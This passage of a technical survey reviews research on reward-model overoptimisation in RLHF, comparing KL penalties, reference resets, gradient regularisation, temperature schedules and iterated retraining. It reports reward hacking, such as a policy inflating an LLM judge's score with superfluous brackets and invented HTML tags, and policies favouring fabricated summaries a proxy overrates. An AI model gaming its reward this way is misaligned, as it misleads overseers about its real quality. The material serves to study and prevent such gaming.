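|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised the win rate by about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B. They made no meaningful difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which already had the highest win rate with a fixed penalty. The smallest Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them.

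A badly chosen β does not explain these gains, because Ackermann and colleagues tried several values both with and without resets. For Pythia 1B, they tried six between 0.03 and 0.08 without resets and five between 0.2 and 0.4 with them. When they plotted gold reward against divergence from the starting policy, the curve for the run with resets was above the curves for all the runs with a fixed β. In Gao and colleagues' KL-penalty experiment, by contrast, every run followed the same curve.

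Ackermann and colleagues also compared β = 0.3 with resets to β = 0.06 without. By the equivalence, these runs should match after five rounds, or 1,000 steps. When they were compared at step 1,200, the proxy rewards were indeed similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Two policies from the same tilted family with equal proxy rewards would have the same tilt and therefore be the same policy. The resets must therefore have led training to a different kind of policy, and the derivation predicts the proxy reward much better than it predicts true quality.

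Another test kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gave each round the same optimum as the corresponding round with resets. With Pythia 1B, this schedule clearly outperformed a fixed β but did worse than resetting the reference. This experiment is one of the few direct tests of a decaying β against a learned reward model.

Two runs with the same optima can still train at different speeds. In the idealised model, the scheduled run approaches its optimum i times more slowly in round i than the run with resets, because a weaker penalty slows convergence. With β = 1 and five rounds of two time units each, the run with resets reaches a tilt of 4.32 and the scheduled run reaches only 3.63. Some of the schedule's shortfall could therefore come from incomplete training. This problem does not affect the comparison between β = 0.3 with resets and β = 0.06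 without, because the model predicts that both runs reach the same tilt at the end of the fifth round.

### Flat optima as an explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to the shape of the proxy reward around the trained policy. A maximum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely lower the expected reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They argue that a sharp maximum often reflects a mistake in the reward model, because very similar responses should not differ greatly in quality.

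To make this precise, they assume that the true reward is Lipschitz, which means that two responses a distance δ apart can differ in true reward by at most Lδ for some constant L. Let σ be the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The true probability that a judge prefers one of these responses then lies between σ(−Lδ) and σ(Lδ). If the reward model scores them more than K apart, with K larger than Lδ, its predicted probability is wrong by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ). The extra loss on such a pair is at least twice the square of that error, so on average

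extra Bradley-Terry loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P(sharp pair)

where P(sharp pair) is the probability that two responses from the policy form such a pair. For example, if Lδ is 0.2 and K is 2, the predicted probability is off by at least 0.33, and every sharp pair adds at least 0.22 to the loss. A policy that rarely produces sharp pairs avoids this source of error.

The rest of the argument connects flatness in the network's weights to the rarity of sharp pairs. The proof assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy with fixed covariance, neither of which describes a language model. It also needs a distance between responses, which must reflect meaning for the Lipschitz assumption to hold, because an accurate summary and one with an invented quotation may share nearly all their words. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring this distance in the model's internal representations, but acknowledge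 that in mathematics only one exact answer may deserve any reward.

Flatness also can't reveal every reward model error. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores everywhere is wrong over a broad, smooth region, and a policy can exploit it without reaching a sharp maximum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that favouring flat maxima could cause overoptimisation in such a case, although they did not observe this.

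The measurements fit this explanation. In a run with Pythia 1B, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset and fell once the reward levelled off. Sharpness, estimated as the largest drop in reward across 32 random changes to the weights, fell at the same time. So did the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses, as labelled by the gold model. The reward model was therefore more accurate on the policy's current responses when the next round began. Longer rounds also gave more gold reward at a given divergence, as expected if the explanation is right, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute.

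This evidence is correlational, since these quantities could fall together simply because the policy is settling. The explanation also needs a reason why a single long run would not find an equally flat region. Ackermann and colleagues argue that after a reset, the penalty holds the policy near the accurate region found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty toward the original reference does not.

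### Results that favour other methods

The advantage of resets largely disappeared when Ackermann and colleagues moved to AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for training the reward models and judged the final responses. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models for 500 or 1,000 steps, using the win rate during training to decide when to stop early.

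| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

At 3 billion parameters, resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter results come from one of three repetitions, each with a newly trained starting policy and reward model. Resets did worse than the KL penalty in two of the repetitions, by 2.8 and 0.5 points, and better in the other, by 3.9 points. Their best result, 42.4%, came with the most accurate reward model, which is discouraging for a method meant to compensate for an inaccurate one.

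Early stopping may explain part of the difference from the summarisation task. A 500-step run allows only two resets at the interval used there, and if every method stops near its best point, preventing a later decline matters less.

Gradient regularisation, the last row of the table, favours flat maxima directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared size of the policy gradient from the objective. It therefore penalises steepness instead of distance from a reference. The code computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance ε along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and divides the change in the gradient by ε. This gives the direction in which the gradient's size changes fastest. In one set-up, the calculation lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

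Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at every size on AlpacaFarm, and at 3 billion parameters Ackermann and colleagues tried only one strength of it, so more tuning can't explain its lead there. On the summarisation task, it reached at most 58.4% in their single-seed ablations with Pythia 1B, below the 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty and the 78.1% for resets in the main comparison. The ablations may not have matched the main runs in every respect, but they don't support the idea that gradient regularisation is always better.

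### The same task with a judge and with a checker

Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward for correctness. One came from a rule that checked the final answer, and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and produced a score from 1 to 5. Both versions added rewards for formatting and used a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

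| Test accuracy on GSM8K | 0.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

For the larger model, the same KL penalty lowered performance by half a point under the rule-based reward and prevented a collapse from 37.5% to 1.9% under the judge. For the smaller model, it lowered performance by 7.9 points under the rule-based reward and raised it by 3.5 under the judge. This is unusually direct evidence that a finding about the KL penalty under a verifiable reward may not carry over to a reward the policy can exploit. Without regularisation, the smaller policy raised its score from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, while its accuracy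 peaked early and then fell.

None of these mathematics experiments included reference resets. They show that gradient regularisation can outperform a KL penalty, but not that it would outperform resets. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune either penalty for these tasks, so a better β might have narrowed the gap.

Gradient regularisation also helped with a rule-based reward on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% accuracy with it and 54.8% without it. Between steps 250 and 1,000, the unregularised model's accuracy on the questions that were initially hardest for it fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while the regularised model's rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues describe the unregularised model's focus on easier questions as a form of reward hacking. It could equally be called uneven learning, since the rule still identified correct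 answers.

### References that follow the policy

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, moved the reference during DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. They tested hard updates, which copy the policy into the reference every τ steps, and soft updates, which shift the reference's weights a little way toward the policy's at every step:

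reference weights ← α × policy weights + (1 − α) × reference weights

A soft update limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it moves. Suppose that averaging the weights also averages the log-probabilities, which is roughly true for two very similar models, and that the reference closes the gap to the policy at rate a per unit of time. In the idealised model of penalised training, the gap in tilt settles at 1/(a + β), after which both policy and reference keep moving at a/(a + β) times the unpenalised speed. Because they never stop moving, a developer still has to decide when to end the run.

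On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their most consistent gains with α between 0.5 and 0.6. At those values, the three most recent versions of the policy make up at least 87% of the reference, so the reference does very little to keep the policy close to the starting model. Hard updates every 512 steps gave statistically significant improvements over standard DPO in both dialogue and summarisation.

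Their explanation is that the DPO loss flattens and its gradient shrinks as the policy learns to separate the preferred response from the rejected one. If training has already lowered the probability of both responses and shifted that probability to text outside the dataset, the weak gradient makes the shift hard to reverse. Moving the reference to the current policy restores the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues had shown DPO shifting probability to unseen sequences in a small simulated task, and both kinds of reference update reduced that shift on the same task.

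Moving the reference policy raised a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rates on Reddit summaries by 8.4% for DPO, 14.3% for IPO and 15% for KTO. At equal divergence from the starting model, GPT-4 also rated the responses higher on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, although that comparison used only 150 provocative prompts.

Ackermann and colleagues found no such benefit on the same summarisation task. DPO with resets was 1.4 points worse than ordinary DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the differences for the other models were also small and inconsistent. They suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp maxima resets could help avoid. That would explain their result but not the gains Gorbatovski and colleagues measured. The DPO explanation does not apply to GRPO either, because GRPO trains on the policy's own responses and does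 not lower the probability of both responses in a fixed pair. Resets may therefore help the two kinds of training for different reasons.

### Resetting the policy itself

Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023, *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*) resets the policy and leaves the reference unchanged. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. Every n steps, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the starting model. Methods that use a value network keep it through the reset, so the policy recovers faster. Elastic Reset tries to undo drift without giving up much reward, which is the opposite of what a reference reset aims to do.

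One test of the method was translation from French to German through English. Training used only French and German sentence pairs, so the intermediate English could get worse while the German improved. Both the English and the German were scored on held-out text with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Method | German (task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
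| No penalty | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all the gain in German while the English stayed as good as the frozen model's. The final scores slightly overstate its performance, because each reset immediately improves the English and the last one came 4,000 steps before the end of a 50,000-step run. Comparing the methods at equal German scores throughout training avoids this problem, and Elastic Reset still had the best English.

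It is not entirely clear how the reset repairs the English. The average keeps 99% of its previous value at each update, so the influence of any earlier version halves about every 69 updates. By the first reset, at step 23,000, essentially nothing of the starting model would remain in the average. If the code followed this description exactly, the improvement came from averaging the most recent weights rather than from the return toward the starting model that the name implies.

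In a test closer to RLHF, a small GPT-2 model learned to complete film reviews positively, with a learned sentiment classifier as the reward. Elastic Reset reached a sentiment score of 0.611, against 0.596 for PPO with a much stronger KL penalty. Drift was measured by perplexity on real reviews, where lower is better, and was 33.32 for Elastic Reset against 33.45 for PPO. These differences are smaller than the reported uncertainties. Perplexity would also stay low for a policy that exploits the classifier but still models real reviews well, so the experiment does not establish whether Elastic Reset raises the peak in true quality.

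## Scheduling exploration against a fixed reward model

The KL coefficient and the reference policy limit how far training can move a policy, while exploration affects which responses the policy can learn from. Exploring means sampling responses to which the policy assigns low probability. A good answer that is never sampled becomes more likely only if training on similar answers raises its probability.

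Most methods for scheduling exploration come from training with verifiable rewards, where an unusual response with a high reward is usually correct. A learned reward model may give such a response a higher score than it deserves.

### How training uses up its own variation

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO adjust the probabilities of sampled tokens according to their advantages, and tend to make a policy more certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics and coding problems with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. This rapid loss of entropy is called entropy collapse.

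A short calculation shows where the entropy goes. Suppose an update changes the logit of each token a by Δz(a). To first order, the token's probability changes by π(a) times the difference between Δz(a) and the average change. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π(a), Δz(a))

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. A token's logit rises with its advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when a rare token does. In a choice between two tokens, entropy grows until the better one reaches a probability of one half, and shrinks after that. A pretrained model usually starts past that point. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

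GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of responses that are all correct or all wrong, so a nearly certain policy has little left to learn from. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 43% chance of being all correct, and at 99% the chance is 92%. A problem it solves 1% of the time is just as unproductive, because 92% of its groups are all wrong.

Cui and colleagues also found that one curve describes the relation between validation performance R and entropy H in each run:

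R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. At zero entropy the curve reaches b − a, which they interpret as a ceiling on performance. The fit is close, but it is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it looks, because entropy falls and performance rises throughout these runs, so some smooth curve would fit them in any case. The curve also covers only runs in which nobody intervened. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers still disagree about whether entropy has to collapse for performance to improve.

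Cui and colleagues' remedies suggest that it is at least partly avoidable. Clip-Cov blocks updates from a few randomly chosen tokens with positive covariance, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to the tokens with the largest covariance. The *Recipe* page in the documentation of the verl training library reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

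PPO's clipping rule affects entropy too. With the usual bound of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO uses a higher upper bound to let rare tokens rise further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* reports that tighter clipping at the lower bound, which limits how far a token's probability can fall, also raises entropy and can prevent collapse.

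Entropy collapse can harm more than learning speed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models with more severe collapse were more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

### Entropy bonuses and adaptive temperature

The oldest remedy adds an entropy bonus, τ H(π), to the objective. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Efficiency and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that it made results worse. They attribute this to groups in which all responses get the same reward. The reward gradient is zero in these groups, so the bonus alone determines the update and pushes the policy towards randomness whether or not its answers were right. Such groups become more common as the policy improves.

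*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) avoids this by adding a capped entropy term to each token's advantage and treating that term as a constant when computing gradients. The update then gives extra weight to tokens the policy chose under uncertainty, without directly pushing the policy to become more uncertain.

Liao and colleagues instead left the objective alone and changed the sampling temperature T. Let H₀ be the average entropy of the first batch and H the current entropy. After each step they set

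T ← T × (1 + T log(H₀/H) / (log V + log log V))

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For V = 150,000 the denominator is about 14.4, so if entropy has halved, a temperature of 1 rises to 1.05. The formula assumes that one token dominates each choice and that all the others lie equally far below it.

In the last 40% of training, they replaced H₀ with a target that falls along a cosine curve:

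H_target = H₀ [η + (1 − η) × ½(1 + cos(πu))]

Here π is the number 3.14…, and u runs from 0 to 1 over the annealing phase. They used η = 0.9, so the target ends only 10% below its starting value. Values of 0.8 and 0.85 were unstable. The temperature therefore keeps rising during what they call annealing, though more slowly, to compensate for the policy getting sharper by itself.

They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on 10,000 math problems, using a rule-based reward, β = 0 and eight responses per problem. They repeated each run three times. The table shows the smaller model's averages over four benchmarks. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct.

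| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2% | 79.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 49.7% | 78.4% |
| GRPO with adaptive temperature | 51.4% | 81.8% |
| GRPO with adaptive temperature and annealing | 51.9% | 80.7% |

Adaptive temperature mainly improved pass@16, and annealing lost about half of that gain but slightly improved ordinary accuracy. These effects are small. The larger model's headline improvement on the AIME 2024 competition problems, from 37.5% to 42.8%, also depends on a separate technique that gives harder problems more samples; without it, the score was 39.8%.

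### Temperatures that vary within a response

A single temperature treats every token alike, although a few choices determine most of what a response will be. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, start each response at a high temperature and cool it as the response gets longer. In their method, Exploratory Annealed Decoding, the temperature at token t is

T_t = max(1 + T_max − exp(t/d), T_min)

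with T_max = 1.2 and, for their smaller models, T_min = 0.1. The first few tokens, which are often boilerplate, keep a temperature of 1.

They argue that later tokens have lower entropy because they depend on more context. They present this as a consequence of information theory, but it is not true of every sequence. If a response opens with a fixed phrase and then gives one of two answers, for example, entropy rises at the answer. Their measurements support the claim better. Entropy fell with position in a Llama 3 model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and answers that branched off early gave better majority votes than those that did so late.

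The parameter d sets how slowly the temperature falls within a response, and it grows with the training step s as 25 + 5s. At the start of training, the formula gives a temperature of 0.1 by about the 19th token, so sampling is close to greedy for nearly all of a long response. After 200 steps, the temperature takes about 760 tokens to fall that far. Randomness decreases within each response but increases over the run, so the schedule does not explore early in training and exploit later.

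Yang and colleagues compared their schedule with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on mathematics problems with a rule-based reward. The schedule gave better pass@16 than all three, though its advantage shrank when they raised the number of training samples per prompt from 8 to 16. When another group later reran the comparison, the schedule barely beat a fixed temperature of 1.2.

That rerun comes from *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to set its own temperature. Before each token, a small network takes the model's internal state as input and determines whether to change the temperature. If so, it draws a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. GRPO trains this network on the same advantages as the policy, so temperatures that led to correct answers become more likely. The experiments trained Qwen3 base models on the MATH problems.

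| Training temperature | 1.7B, accuracy | 1.7B, pass@8 | 4B, accuracy | 4B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Falling within each response | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| Learned | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

For the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the fixed temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 improved accuracy by 1.1 points, and learning the temperature added another 1.3. For the smaller model, the gains were 0.5 and 1.1 points, respectively. Comparing a schedule with a poorly chosen fixed temperature can therefore make the schedule look better than it is. The learned temperature rose, fell and rose again during training, and it was higher on harder problems.

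Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, tested two simpler ideas on 1.5-billion-parameter models. One uses a high temperature for tokens whose entropy is among the highest of recent tokens and a low temperature for the rest. It raised average accuracy on four benchmarks to 26.7%, compared with 24.6% for a fixed temperature of 1.2. But more varied sampling during training does not always produce a more varied policy. On the AIME 2025 problems, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell to 40.5%, below the results for both fixed temperatures tested and the untrained model's 44.4%.

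Their other idea is to sample each prompt at several temperatures, to hedge against choosing a bad one. A mixture of 1.0 and four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 did as well as 1.0 alone, although temperatures above 1.4 trained poorly by themselves. Even when the other four were around 3, accuracy fell only from 0.56 to 0.51. A checker limits the harm from high temperatures because it gives the incoherent responses they produce a reward of zero.

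Zhuang and colleagues also raised the temperature during training, as earlier work recommended. Increases of 0.1 every 50 steps worked about as well as a steady rise, while increases of 0.05 every 25 steps did worse. With verifiable rewards, several successful schedules increased randomness over the run to offset the policy's falling entropy.

### Correcting for the sampling distribution

Sampling at a temperature other than 1 draws responses from a distribution π_T that differs from the policy π in the objective. Importance sampling corrects the average update by weighting each response by π(y)/π_T(y).

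The correction makes the updates noisier. Yang and colleagues prove that the average squared weight is smallest at T = 1 and grows as the temperature rises or falls from there. For example, if a token has three options with probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, the same as the three summaries, sampling it at T = 1.5 gives an average squared weight of 1.023. The weights multiply from token to token, so after 100 such choices the average squared weight is about 10. Yang and colleagues therefore cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias. Their schedule improved pass@16 without the correction, but needed it for lasting gains in the worst of 16 responses.

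The alternative is to divide the logits by the sampling temperature when computing the update, so that training optimises the distribution it samples from. Zhou and colleagues do this, and Zhuang and colleagues found it more stable than sampling at one temperature and updating at another. The finished model then behaves differently at temperature 1, because training did not optimise that distribution.

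### Weaker penalties where the model is unsure

The KL penalty also discourages exploration, and a developer can relax it selectively. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight the penalty at each token by how certain the reference policy was there:

penalty = E[C^κ log(π/π_ref)], with C = (H_max − H_ref)/H_max

H_ref is the reference model's entropy at that token, and H_max is the largest possible entropy. With the paper's exponent κ = 150, the penalty falls to 22% of its full strength when the certainty C is 0.99, and to less than 0.1% when C is 0.95.

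In one experiment, an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model learned to add numbers of up to seven digits, showing its working, and was then trained with reinforcement learning to add eight-digit numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. Errors came mostly from a few tokens where the model had to copy an eighth digit but treated the number as having only seven. Under an ordinary KL penalty, the model's probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to its starting value. Under the weighted penalty, it rose and stayed high, and accuracy improved faster. The advantage appeared for exponents from 10 to 500, but the error margins over nine random seeds were wide.

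Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, vary the penalty by prompt. They show that if training maximises pass@k instead of ordinary accuracy, the optimum is the usual tilted policy with a separate coefficient for each prompt:

β_eff = β / (k(1 − p)^(k−1))

where p is the probability of a correct answer under the optimal policy. For k = 4, a prompt that the policy almost never solves gets a coefficient of about β/4, and one that it solves 90% of the time gets 250β. The policy therefore has little incentive to concentrate further on problems it can already solve. Matrenok and colleagues add that no exploration method has yet become standard in this field.

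### What changes when the reward is learned

The usual advice in reinforcement learning is to explore early and exploit late, on the basis that trying an option reveals what it is worth. If the feedback is only noisy, more trials average the noise away. But when a fixed reward model scores a response wrongly, it gives that response the same wrong score every time, so more sampling finds more of the model's errors without correcting any.

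The three-summary example shows how quickly this can happen. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the probability of the fabricated summary from 0.001 to 0.008, and the chance of it appearing at least once in 64 samples from about 6% to 40%. In a typical group at the higher temperature, with 40 vague summaries, 23 accurate ones and one fabrication, GRPO gives the fabrication an advantage of 3.1 and each accurate summary 1.2. A checker that could look up the quotation would have rejected the fabrication, and the extra exploration would have wasted one sample.

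Importance weights matter more here than with a checker. A fabricated summary sampled at T = 1.5 should have a weight of about one eighth, which cancels its eightfold increase in frequency. With this correction, the error is sampled more often but each sample has less effect, so the average push towards it stays roughly the same, whereas without the correction the push is about eight times stronger.

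Training would produce a common flaw many times at any temperature. Liao and colleagues' runs each generated about 240,000 responses, so a flaw that appeared in one response in a thousand across all prompts would turn up some 240 times at T = 1. If it appeared in one in a million, a run would have only a 21% chance of producing it. At T = 1.5, a single choice that rare becomes about 80 times more likely, and the run would produce it about 19 times. High temperatures therefore raise the probability of the rarest responses by the largest factor, and the reward model's training data covers those responses least.

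Exploring early also weakens the close match between the policy's responses and the reward model's training data at the start of a run. For a token as uncertain as the choice among the three summaries, sampling at T = 1.5 adds 0.019 nats of divergence. A response with 100 such tokens therefore comes from a distribution 1.9 nats from the reference before any training. Most tokens are more predictable, but many responses are longer than 100 tokens.

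Lowering the sampling temperature later can hide an error the policy has learned, but it does not remove it. A lower temperature at deployment helps if the finished policy still prefers the accurate summary. For the policy trained at β = 0.38, sampling at T = 0.5, with each summary treated as one token, cuts fabrication from 3.8% to 0.2% and raises gold reward from 0.75 to 0.97. For the policy trained at β = 0.1, which nearly always fabricates, the same change removes the few remaining accurate summaries.

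Entropy is also a poor guide to when exploration should increase. In the example, it falls from 0.62 nats at the start to 0.56 at β = 0.38. Liao and colleagues' rule would raise the temperature in response, even though gold reward peaks at that point. At β = 0.2, gold reward is close to zero, but a developer who watched only entropy would think exploration was healthy. Entropy is back up to 0.69 nats because the policy divides its responses between accurate and fabricated summaries.

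Some of the methods that work best with a checker could make matters worse with a reward model. The network that learns to set the temperature would be trained on the reward model's scores, so it would learn to explore wherever that leads to high scores, whether or not the responses deserve them. Zhou and colleagues advise caution about using their method without reliable verification. The certainty-weighted KL penalty could vanish at the point where a response goes wrong. If the three summaries were alternatives for a single token, the reference model's certainty would be 0.44, and raising that to the power of 150 leaves practically no penalty. If a separate token determined whether the summary included an invented quotation, and the reference model almost always picked the token that avoided one, most of the penalty would remain.

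Training for the best of several responses has a similar problem. Matrenok and colleagues show that, with graded scores, maximising the expected best score among k responses amounts to stretching the upper end of the reward scale. In the three-summary example with β = 1 and k = 4, the policy that solves their equation fabricates 4.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% under the ordinary objective. Gold reward falls from 0.52 to 0.33. A developer using this objective with a learned reward would need a larger β.

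Narrow sampling is not safe either, because the objective's optimum does not depend on the sampling temperature. A policy that avoids a reward model error only because it has not sampled responses that exploit it may still find them later in the run. Low temperatures also make the policy less likely to sample good responses that the reward model scores correctly, and a policy that settles early on vague summaries never learns to write accurate ones. Exploration is most justified when unusual responses mostly deserve their high scores, which is hard to know without checking some of them.

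The experiments on temperature schedules and selective KL penalties described above can't show how these effects balance, because they all used tasks whose answers a program could check. Gao and colleagues' design could test this by training the same policy against the same proxy with a constant, a falling and a rising temperature, then plotting gold reward against both proxy reward and divergence from the starting policy. If the curves coincided, the temperature would affect only how fast a run reaches its peak, and the developer could compensate by stopping at a different step. If gold reward peaked lower in the runs with more exploration, the added randomness would be leading the policy to errors in the proxy that it would have missed at a lower temperature.

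## Exploration when new preference data are collected during training

Exploration can help correct the reward model's errors as well as find them when people label some of the policy's new responses and the developer retrains the reward model on their choices. A labelled response that exploits an error then becomes training data for correcting that error. Developers call repeating this cycle of labelling, retraining and further optimisation iterated RLHF, or online RLHF when the models change after every small batch of labels.

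### How an exploited error becomes evidence

In the three-summary example, the reward model scores the fabricated summary above the accurate one. A judge whose choices follow the gold rewards would prefer the accurate one 95% of the time, so a few dozen comparisons between the two should reverse the ranking. Such comparisons are hard to obtain, because a comparison only helps if exactly one of its two summaries is fabricated. The table shows how many of 1,000 comparisons meet that condition.

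| Current policy | Share fabricated | Both responses from the current policy | One from the current policy, one from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |
| β = 0.38 | 3.8% | 74 | 39 |
| β = 0.25 | 14.9% | 254 | 150 |
| β = 0.1 | 98.7% | 26 | 986 |

Labelling the reference policy's responses would hardly ever expose the error. A policy that has begun to exploit the error produces plenty of evidence of it, but one that exploits it almost every time produces little, because nearly all its pairs consist of two fabrications. Some restraint on the policy during data collection therefore helps even when the reward model can be repaired. Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy avoids the problem of paired fabrications.

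Once the reward model has learned the correct scores, a weak KL penalty is no longer dangerous. Training at β = 0.1 gave a gold reward of −1.96 with the faulty scores and would give almost exactly 1 with the corrected ones.

Labelling new responses during training corrects the reward model where it overrates responses, because optimisation makes those responses more common. But when the reward model underrates an excellent response, training makes that response rarer, so nobody labels it and the mistake persists. Finding such responses takes deliberate exploration.

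### An estimate for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit of retraining. Suppose a run covers a total distance d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. A round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

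so the gain over a single round is b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.48, four rounds add about 2.5 to the single-round peak of 1.79, for a total of 4.28.

The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant. This requires each new reward model to be as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy, and the current policy to have as much room for improvement as the starting policy had. Each round presumably needs a full set of new comparisons, so four rounds need about four times as many labels as one. A fairer comparison would be with a single reward model trained on all of those labels from the start, but the formula can't be used to predict which would do better.

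The other assumption is that the distances from successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues based it on their observation that d grows steadily during PPO training. It is exact for the tilted policies of a normally distributed reward if every round moves the policy in the same direction, but a corrected reward model may move it in a different direction. When a normal distribution shifts in unrelated directions, the divergences add instead of their square roots, so four rounds of length 1.12 end at a divergence of 5 nats from the start instead of 20.

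Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. The σ√(2K) bound on the gain in gold reward gives a rough estimate of that number. At 20 nats, if gold scores are normally distributed with unit variance, no policy can gain more than 6.3, and the formula exceeds that from the thirteenth round on. The formula also implies that the best total distance grows in proportion to k, so four rounds could repeat the best single run four times and reach a gold reward of 7.2 at 321 nats. That seems optimistic, since a policy that has already improved has less left to gain.

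### Four rounds of retraining

The closest test is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy against 70-million-parameter reward models, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. In each of four rounds, they collected labels on pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, retrained the reward model from its original checkpoint and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

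In the first round, gold reward collapsed and became negative once KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds of retraining, with the policy restarted from the supervised model each time, gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence. Proxy and gold rewards also grew closer with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round, regardless of the design.

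Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage came from having more data, because a constant-size sample from all the rounds did less well. Newer labels also helped. A reward model trained only on the latest round's labels prevented the collapse even though it had no more data than the first one. Averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models was no better than using the latest one at this size. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores, or taking the lowest of them, came close to pooling the labels.

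Results depended heavily on which weights each round started from. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst, although it most closely resembles the k-round formula. Those runs overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with mean gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy over prolonged training. Runs that started from a mixture of old and new weights improved steadily on average, but the worst seeds did not recover.

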